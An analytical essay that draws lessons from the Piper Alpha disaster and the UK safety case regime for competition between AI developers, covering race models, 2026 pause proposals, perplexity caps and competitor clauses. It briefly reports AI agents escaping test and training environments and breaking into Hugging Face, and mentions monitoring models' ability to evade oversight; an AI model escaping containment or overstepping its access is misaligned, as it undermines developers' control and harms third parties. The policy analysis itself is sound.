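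Most of the crew followed their training, gathered in the accommodation block and waited for instructions that never came. Cullen found that the platform's manager had taken "no initiative in an attempt to save life". Smoke killed 81 men in the block. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that 61 of the 226 people on board survived, many because they ignored the procedure and climbed down or jumped into the sea.

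### Testing Cullen's findings for override

Cullen found considerable production pressure and even more bad management. His findings do not prove beyond dispute that production pressure overrode safety in any decision, though they come close for two.

The crew restarted the pump to keep oil flowing, which makes the restart the clearest example of production pressure. But they did not know that the valve was missing, so they did not knowingly override safety. Tombs (1990) applies to Piper Alpha the sociologist Barry Turner's theory that disasters happen when people who could act on information do not receive it in a form they can use. The restart fits this theory closely. Occidental could have stopped production for the whole maintenance period, but producing during maintenance can be safe if the permits work.

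The permit system had not worked for some time, and parts of the company knew it. Staff left out signatures and gas test results, and operators often closed permits without looking at the job. They "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure, in words quoted by the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Nine months earlier, a rigger had died after a night shift improvised a lift without a further permit or proper information from the day shift. Occidental pleaded guilty over that death. Its own board of inquiry never examined how well shifts handed over to each other, and Cullen said the company's changes had no lasting effect. Early in 1988, a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about the permits at a meeting at company headquarters.

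Occidental let its permit system decay even though it had been warned and the system cost little to operate properly. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen thought the company was too easily satisfied, because managers heard of no problems and took that as a sign that there were none. Occidental had also trained people badly. Production pressure could well have contributed, since filling in permits takes time and crews in a hurry may skip steps, but the findings point more directly to complacency.

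Occidental's treatment of the gas pipelines comes much closer to an override. In 1986 consultants told the company that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, and that the pipelines would take hours to empty. In 1987 a member of its own loss prevention department warned of an even greater danger to the crew. In 1988 its facilities engineering manager advised that such a fire could destroy the platform's structure within 10 to 15 minutes. The warnings reached the people who could act on them, so Turner's theory does not explain this case. Seabed valves could have cut off the gas before it reached the platform, and fireproofing would have kept the steel standing for longer, but management rejected both "as impractical".

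"Impractical" may mean too expensive, too disruptive to production or too difficult to build. Cullen did not say cost was the reason. In his account, managers did not accept that such a fire would happen and relied on existing shutdown valves and a limited water system, both of which the first explosion made useless. They had never assessed the hazard systematically, which he called "a dangerously superficial approach".

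Rough arithmetic suggests that his diagnosis was right. Suppose the valves and fireproofing would have cost $10 million, and the chance of such a fire over the platform's remaining life was only 1 in 100. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (Paté-Cornell, 1993) puts the property damage in the billions of dollars. A 1% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $20 million, before counting the deaths. On those figures, a company that cared only about money would have paid for the protection, unless it expected its insurers to bear the loss. Occidental may have been trying to save money and miscalculated, or it may never have compared the costs.

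The sprinklers are the other close case. Occidental had known since 1984 that the sprinkler heads clogged. Tests in May 1988 found about half of them blocked in the part of the platform where the fires were later most severe. The company had started to replace the pipes, but the work was behind schedule. It knew of the hazard and the remedy, and it accepted the delay by keeping the platform in production. Only the maintenance budget could show whether money caused the delay.

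The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers working near the platform, and after the explosion nobody could reach them to turn them on. An audit in 1983 had recommended ending the practice. This was a bad trade of one safety risk against another, but there is no sign that time or cost influenced it.

The Tartan and Claymore platforms kept pumping after the first explosion, which fed the fire. Their managers could have stopped at once. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, they knew that Piper Alpha had a problem but not how serious it was, and assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. But the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, and they took 30 to 60 minutes to stop. Nobody had trained them for an emergency on a neighbouring platform. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* adds that the crews did not feel able to stop without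 orders from shore.

The arrangement favoured production because these managers needed permission to stop but not to continue, though there is no evidence that they weighed oil revenue against lives. An earlier shutdown would have starved the oil fire but had less effect on the gas, because the pipelines already held a huge quantity of it.

### Critics who looked beyond the company

In *Paying for the Piper* (1996), Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck went well beyond Cullen and found the explanation in the relationship between the oil companies, the state and the workforce. They concluded that the rush for oil, cost-cutting after the price collapsed in 1986, and a casual workforce with weak unions had produced the bad management that Cullen described.

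The price of oil collapsed from $30 a barrel in November 1985 to $10 in April 1986. According to figures cited by Whyte (1995), the large companies cut their budgets by 30 to 40%, and the industry lost 22,000 jobs that year. The cuts probably affected maintenance to some extent.

However, the clogged sprinklers and the ignored audit date from before the collapse. A cause that affected every operator also cannot by itself explain why the disaster happened on Piper Alpha. A comparison of Occidental's maintenance spending before and after 1986 would settle the matter, ideally one that included operators with better records. Cullen's report does not refute the wider explanation. His task was to establish what caused this disaster and how to prevent others, and he considered industrial relations outside his remit.

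Cullen confirmed part of Carson's argument about the regulator. Paterson recounts that Cullen judged the Department of Energy's visits to Piper Alpha so superficial that they revealed very little about whether the platform was safe. This shows the inspections failed, but not that the department was lenient with Occidental to protect oil production.

### The safety case regime

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the energy department to the HSE in 1991. Occidental had to pay four fifths of the cost of the inquiry's first part, as Hansard's *Piper Alpha Inquiry* records.

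The main reform was the safety case, in which an operator argues in writing, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe in a given use. Regulations of 1992 require an operator to write one for each installation, which it may not run until the HSE has accepted the safety case. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. It must also show that its management system works and that it has arrangements to audit that system. Cullen wanted the safety case to demonstrate that the crew would have a temporary refuge in an emergency and a way off the platform. An operator that fails to follow the procedures in its own safety case may commit a crime.

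For Piper Alpha, this would have meant a formal assessment of a gas fire. Management could still have decided against seabed valves, but it would have had to justify that decision to the HSE with more than an opinion that the fire was unlikely.

Cullen preferred this to more detailed rules because rules encourage firms to comply and stop thinking. Rules also deal badly with accidents in which several components interact, as on Piper Alpha. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told the Commons that writing a rule for every situation offshore was impossible and would obstruct better technology (Hansard 1991). He thought the regulator should probe the operator's assessments and test the results. This is the Robens philosophy, with the important addition that the operator must persuade an inspector before it starts work.

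Some in the industry also saw priorities change. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* quotes Martin Lovegrove, a banker who specialised in oil, as saying in 1990 that the emphasis was moving from starting up platforms and increasing production to maintaining the platforms properly. His remark tends to support Carson's description of the earlier period.

At first, operators resubmitted their safety cases every three years, and the HSE came to think that each round achieved less than the one before. Companies had also hired consultants to do complicated risk calculations that managers did not really treat as their own. New regulations in 2005 replaced the resubmissions with a thorough review every five years and required operators to describe how they had consulted their workers.

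### "Not required back"

A safety case depends on what the workers know, and many of them were afraid to speak. Most worked for contractors and could lose their place on a platform without a formal dismissal. In the 1991 debate, the Labour MP Chris Mullin said contract workers who asked questions, even about safety, expected to find "not required back" on their file. Gavin Strang, another Labour MP, said the oil companies had blacklisted some of his constituents.

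Wakeham replied that the government would not tolerate victimisation and asked for evidence. The request was fair but hard to meet, since a worker who fears a blacklist has little reason to sign a statement. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence either way. Wakeham pointed out that regulations of 1989 let all offshore workers, unionised or not, elect safety representatives. Labour MPs wanted unions to appoint the representatives, arguing that union backing would give them more power to object. Cullen thought that union appointment "could be of some benefit" but did not recommend it.

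Two years later, in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, a Glasgow professor was still describing an industry that had controlled its workers through "fear, intimidation and apathy". The professor credited Cullen with making reluctant companies adopt modern safety management.

The best evidence on what happened afterwards comes from interviews. In a 1995 paper, Whyte reported the views of an "admittedly small group" of offshore workers and argued that managers should hear such views without having to accept them uncritically. For the 1999 thesis, Whyte interviewed more offshore workers, some of them on their way to or from the platforms, as well as onshore managers and government inspectors. The interviews covered, among other things, the effects of an industry-wide cost-cutting campaign that the companies had launched in 1993, a year after the safety case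 regulations. Whyte concluded that the new system had not protected workers from the risks, that fear of victimisation still kept them from taking a full part in safety, and that the HSE had failed to stop the regime from gradually deteriorating.

These interviews are good evidence that fear persisted among the people Whyte met, but they don't show how common it was across the workforce. Whyte openly takes the workers' side in the thesis, and the offshore workers' organisation OILC opened its library and files for the research. Still, managers' records would hardly capture this kind of fear, because it stops people from reporting anything.

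Woolfson blamed the politics of deregulation for making the inspectors timid. On Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, inspectors found serious failures of safety management, some nearly a year old, and asked the owners for a written reply within 28 days. A 1994 law had given businesses more elaborate ways to appeal against regulators' demands.

### What the safety case achieved

After Deepwater Horizon, the American commission on the spill recommended something close to the British system. The law professor Rena Steinzor objected strongly, first in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* and then at length in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). Steinzor argues that a safety case amounts to management discretion, which overworked officials check mostly on paper. The public cannot read the safety case, and workers'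 representatives can see all of it only in limited circumstances.

Steinzor also argued that Britain sets too low a standard, treating a rig as safe if accidents kill no more than 1 in 1,000 workers and asking operators to spend no more than £1 million to save a life. This describes the law too harshly. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is the most the HSE will normally tolerate, and an operator below that limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The £1 million is not a ceiling either, because the law excuses an employer only when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But 1 in 1,000 is a high limit, more than twenty times the death rate in British factories in the 1960s.

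Steinzor's best evidence came from the HSE's own 2007 report on its inspections of about 100 installations. More than half had physical plant in poor condition. The ventilation systems that should seal the crew's refuge against smoke and gas failed 64% of their tests, nearly twenty years after smoke killed 81 men in Piper Alpha's accommodation. Companies said the problems affected only equipment that was not critical to safety, but the inspectors answered that such equipment can weaken critical systems in a major accident. They also found that managers relied too heavily on risk assessments to justify running with degraded equipment. That finding is a problem for the whole approach because it suggests that an operator can postpone a repair and use a risk assessment to make the delay look like a considered judgement.

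Paterson takes the same inspections as a sign that a basically sound system needed improvement. Inspectors found the platforms' main structures, and the barriers that contain the oil and gas, reasonably well controlled, but pipes, valves and other parts were deteriorating. Maintenance varied widely, even between installations run by one company. Paterson has a point, since all the installations were under the same goal-setting regulation, which allowed good maintenance as well as bad. The regulator also deserves credit for looking for these faults and publishing them, which the energy department had not done on Piper Alpha.

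Kemp and Acheampong are more favourable still. They treat Britain as one of the best examples of how to measure offshore safety, and they attribute a significant improvement in the industry's record to newer technology and a better understanding of risk. They argue that spending on safety is an investment that can benefit the operator as well as society. Deepwater Horizon cost BP and its partners close to $65 billion. Kemp and Acheampong also accept that some of the costs of accidents fall on people outside the company. Oil companies have helped to pay for the Aberdeen research series in which the paper appeared, though the authors take sole responsibility for its views.

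The injury figures support them. The *Health and Safety Report 2021* (2021) from OGUK, the industry's trade body, recorded a fourth consecutive year without a death and the lowest rate of reportable injuries in 25 years. The doctors' comparisons imply a death rate of about 30 per 10,000 workers in 1975. The improvement is too large for any change in counting methods to obscure. The safety case's contribution is less clear, since technology also improved and the fields grew old and familiar.

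Four years without a death is also weak evidence about the risk of another Piper Alpha. If a disaster of that size happened once every 40 years on average, it would cause about four deaths a year in the long run, yet nine out of ten four-year periods would pass without one. Leaks of oil and gas are a better warning, because every such fire begins with a leak. In 2018, thirty years after Piper Alpha, the HSE warned that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster", as Energy Voice reported.

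## How competition between developers bears on safety

Occidental was under production pressure, but it was not racing competitors for the Piper field's oil. It had the right to pump that oil, which would still have been there if the company had stopped to fit seabed valves. An AI developer that stops for six months may lose its customers to a rival with a better model.

Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to take less care than each would choose on its own, because each fears what it will lose if another gets ahead. This pressure can exist without the profit motive, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer indifferent to money might still race because it wants influence over how the world uses AI, or wants to keep that influence from someone worse. A monopolist has no competitor to race, but may still cut testing to save money. An agreement among developers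 to slow down would not stop the monopolist from cutting tests, but a fine for skipping them could work in both cases.

AI developers seem to have both commercial and political motives for competing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", but also worries about leaving AI to authoritarian powers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition can even improve safety when customers notice the failures, as an online retailer would if its AI agent deleted data. But it threatens safety when a developer can get ahead by cutting precautions that its customers don't see.

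### A two-developer example

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model, and each can either wait for its safety tests or release early. The payoffs below are invented and stand for whatever the developers value, whether money or influence. If both wait, each gets 5. If only one releases early, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. If both release early, each gets 3.

In a simple model of competition, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to release early or wait. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one releases early, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. If both release early, each gets 3. Each developer does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both end up with 3, although both would prefer the 5 they could have had by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety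 slowdown* applied to AI developers in 2026.

Two changes to the payoffs can make waiting attractive:

| What the developers do | A's payoff at first | With a penalty of 3 for early release | If releasing alone pays only 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A releases early, B waits | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| A waits, B releases early | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both release early | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With a penalty of 3, waiting is better for A whatever B does. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, the average penalty for releasing early would fall to 1.5, and both developers would go back to releasing early.

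Now suppose there is no penalty, but a developer that releases alone gets only 4, perhaps because customers distrust an untested model. A's best choice then depends on B. If B waits, A should wait too, getting 5 instead of 4. If B releases early, A should too, getting 3 instead of 1. Assurance is therefore enough, because neither developer has a reason to release early once it is confident that the other will wait. If the chance that B waits is *p*, waiting gives A an average of 1 + 4*p* and releasing early gives it 3 + *p*, so A should wait if *p* is above two thirds. Two developers who would both rather wait can still release early because they don't trust each other enough.

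It is hard to know whether AI developers would slow down if they were assured that their competitors would too. Many say they would, but a company that planned to break an agreement to slow down would say the same.

### A formal model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, succeeding with probability *s* and otherwise causing a disaster.

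In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out money, so the teams race only because they care who wins.

The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose there are *n* teams with the same safety level, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

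*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The best team cuts precautions until its rival no longer has reason to compete, and the larger its lead, the less it has to cut.

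When μ is 2, so that capability matters more, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk. So does information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but if each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from about 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than between two.

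The result about information bears on plans for AI developers to publish how capable their models are. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in November 2026, he acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. An auditor may offer a way around the problem by confirming that a developer is keeping to the agreement without revealing how capable its models are.

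Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The race also happens only once and has a single winner, whereas real developers release models every few months and can become more careful after a scare. Armstrong and colleagues suggested refinements, such as varying the level of enmity between different teams and having the race unfold over time.

Writing from 2026 casts doubt on two further assumptions of the model. The first is that each team's capability is independent of the others'. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models on the output of American models and can steal American algorithms. The second is that safety always slows a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices attract talented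 staff. If so, some precautions would help a company compete. Both points suggest that the model overstates what a team loses by being careful, but teams would still have an incentive to cut precautions that bring no such benefit.

### The case against pausing alone

AI companies often cite the race to explain why they don't simply stop. In June 2026 Anthropic conceded that a single company could pause more easily than several could together, but said this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In full, the argument needs three premises:

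1. If one developer pauses alone, its rivals will carry on and take its place at the frontier.
2. The developer that pauses is more careful than those rivals.
3. The world is safer with the careful developer at the frontier, even if its presence speeds up the race.

If all of these are true, a careful developer should not pause alone.

Rivals would very probably gain from a long pause, but a developer that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still lead. There is some evidence from 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Altman said the incident forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent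 escaped from a training environment, and that the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". In November, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

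OpenAI was still one of the leading developers in December, so a company can apparently survive a brief pause, but none has tried pausing for a year. The AI Futures Project's point about Chinese companies is also little reassurance to a developer that pauses alone, because those companies could still learn from other American companies' models.

The argument against pausing assumes that the developer making it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot each be more careful than the other, although both could be more careful than some third company. Citing the argument as a reason to carry on gives outsiders no evidence of care, whereas pausing at a cost gives them some. Anthropic has also committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, and did so before its rivals had agreed to match it. However, Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to the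 Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. To compare the companies properly, the same outsiders would need to inspect all of them.

The premise that a careful developer's presence makes the world safer is the hardest to test. Amodei defends it by describing a "race to the top". He asks recruits who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. One company could plausibly influence others this way, and Amodei is well placed to see it happen. But he is also an interested party, and he does not say how many practices spread this way or how much risk they removed.

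Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence on the others, but it also speeds up the whole field. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 20% if a careless developer builds a very powerful AI first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful developer joins the race and wins half the time, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if its entry also hurries everyone, leaving less time for safety research and adding six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so the argument against pausing unilaterally rests partly on the judgement of companies that have an interest in the answer.

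The argument from competition is much stronger when used to support rules that bind everyone. Used this way, it resembles the case that the Robens committee's progressive employers made for raising standards collectively.

### How each developer feeds the race

Critics object that the companies describe the race as an outside pressure, even though they drive it themselves. Each company cites the others' progress as its reason for hurrying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

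The objection is right about who causes the race, but it does not show that one company's withdrawal would end it. In the two-developer example, A and B create the problem together, and neither can fix it by waiting alone. The objection does show that a developer cannot treat the race as something it has no part in causing. If its own releases have made rivals hurry, it should count that harm when it claims that its presence makes the world safer.

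The objection is also stronger against a leader than against a company struggling to keep up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leading team can be more careful the further ahead it is. A joint slowdown would also suit a leader, since it would tend to preserve the lead.

Some critics doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead", in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic's later decision to delay its own training counts somewhat against this, though the six-week delay is a modest sacrifice. Giansiracusa also thought a coordinated slowdown was impossible, partly because Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, would never agree to one. In September Musk responded favourably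 to Amodei's plan, as Karpf notes, but responding this way required no sacrifice from him.

### Proposals for joint limits in 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers and their staff proposed ways to slow down together. Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help, perhaps faster than people can check the results. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models already wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems.

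Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A pause would require several well-resourced companies to take part, a way for each to confirm that the others had stopped, and someone to decide when it began and ended. Anthropic cited arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics, which Anthropic promised to discuss with governments, researchers and rivals over the following months.

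The *Pacing the Frontier* statement followed on July 28. Its signatories, who included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. According to Altman, OpenAI helped to shape the wording. In its own statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepts that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

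Although a statement of this kind is a weak promise, it may still be useful as assurance. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In the version of the two-developer example where assurance is enough, each developer has to believe that the other would rather wait, and a public list of senior signatories makes that easier to believe. The list doesn't help either developer check whether the other is actually waiting.

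Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

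Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what such evaluators could monitor: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government limit how companies divide their computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay for the work and have to give its competitors the results, so it would have little reason to cheat this way.

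On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those gaps are serious if a company gains as much by going ahead while others wait as it does in the original two-developer example, because only a penalty would then make waiting worthwhile.

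They backed perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before, as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, and a lower figure is better. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

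In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code.

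The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports Kaplan's comparison of loss and capability in OpenAI models. Two older models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

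Limiting only pretraining might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on) contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (plausibly 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to those companies, especially once a cap led them to put all their effort into other methods.

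Halving the pace would still give people a good deal more time, so loss still has some use as a measure despite these findings. Kaplan wants to keep it and also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted such a wait, of 14 days, on its own.

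## Clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei was outlining a law for all frontier developers, while the 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. A company that restricts only itself tends to promise less than it asks of the whole industry, because it fears falling behind rivals. Several AI developers have built that reasoning into their safety frameworks.

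A competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Some clauses let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In others, the developer describes the safeguards it thinks the world needs but declines to commit to them on its own. In a few, the developer promises to match a more careful rival.

### OpenAI's permission to relax

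OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the two capability levels the company now uses. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented ways of causing such harm and needs safeguards during development too.

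Some of the changes had no obvious connection to competitors. For example, OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not cope with the most extreme persuasive abilities described in the old version, even with advance warning.

The competitor clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements, subject to four conditions, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

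OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed, and it decides how much evidence is enough. It can test a rival's public model for dangerous abilities and try to get around the model's filters, but it can't easily find out how well the rival protects the model from theft or monitors suspicious users.

OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, although they might not notice if the company relaxed a safeguard without announcing it.

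The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes this assessment too, and attaches no number to "meaningfully".

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also commits the company to sharing information to support that claim. But this condition may not demand much, because the least careful serious competitor sets the minimum. If OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's blocks 60% (invented figures), OpenAI could go down to 61% and still be more protective, though the other conditions might stop it from going that far.

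OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the people who judge whether the conditions are met also run the business that would benefit from relaxing the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

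Such a clause can still discourage carelessness, because a developer gains less from releasing early if its rival will do the same. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer got 7 if it released early while the other waited, and 5 if both waited. If the other developer was certain to respond by releasing early too, the first would get only 3, so it would do better to wait. But the threat to respond this way works only if the rival believes it and the response comes quickly, and OpenAI's conditions make a quick response less likely. They also limit the damage if the threat fails, which is probably the better priority when the harm would fall on the public.

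OpenAI was still using its 2025 Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May, when it introduced a separate framework for legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company applied the Preparedness Framework to a forthcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

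### Marginal risk and the ratchet

OpenAI's clause relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus poses a high total risk, but its marginal risk may be close to zero if a rival's model already gives the same explanation to anyone who asks.

A developer can be right about marginal risk every time and still help create a very dangerous situation. Suppose the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in a given year starts at 1%, and developers regard an increase of 0.2 percentage points as too small to matter. Ten releases that each add 0.2 points would triple the risk to 3%. Every step looks small because each developer compares its model with a world that already contains the previous ones. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and nothing lowers it again.

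A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent this. If developers had agreed never to let it exceed 1.5%, the first two releases would have brought it to 1.4%, and the third would have broken the limit. Developers already use fixed baselines for some purposes: OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. A fixed baseline keeps a capability from looking harmless just because it has become common. But it only helps decide whether a model is dangerous. A developer can accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that relaxing the safeguards would add little risk.

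Marginal reasoning also fails when several developers cause a risk together. Suppose attackers can use either of two models, and the chance of an attack is 1% if both models have filters and 2% otherwise. If neither has a filter, each developer can truthfully say that adding its own would change nothing, even though adding both would halve the risk.

The argument is strongest for misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. It is much weaker when the danger comes from a developer's model acting autonomously. Better or worse safeguards at other companies would have made no difference when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer that relaxed monitoring of its agents because a rival had done so would add a new risk. A competitor clause would be easier to defend if it covered only misuse.

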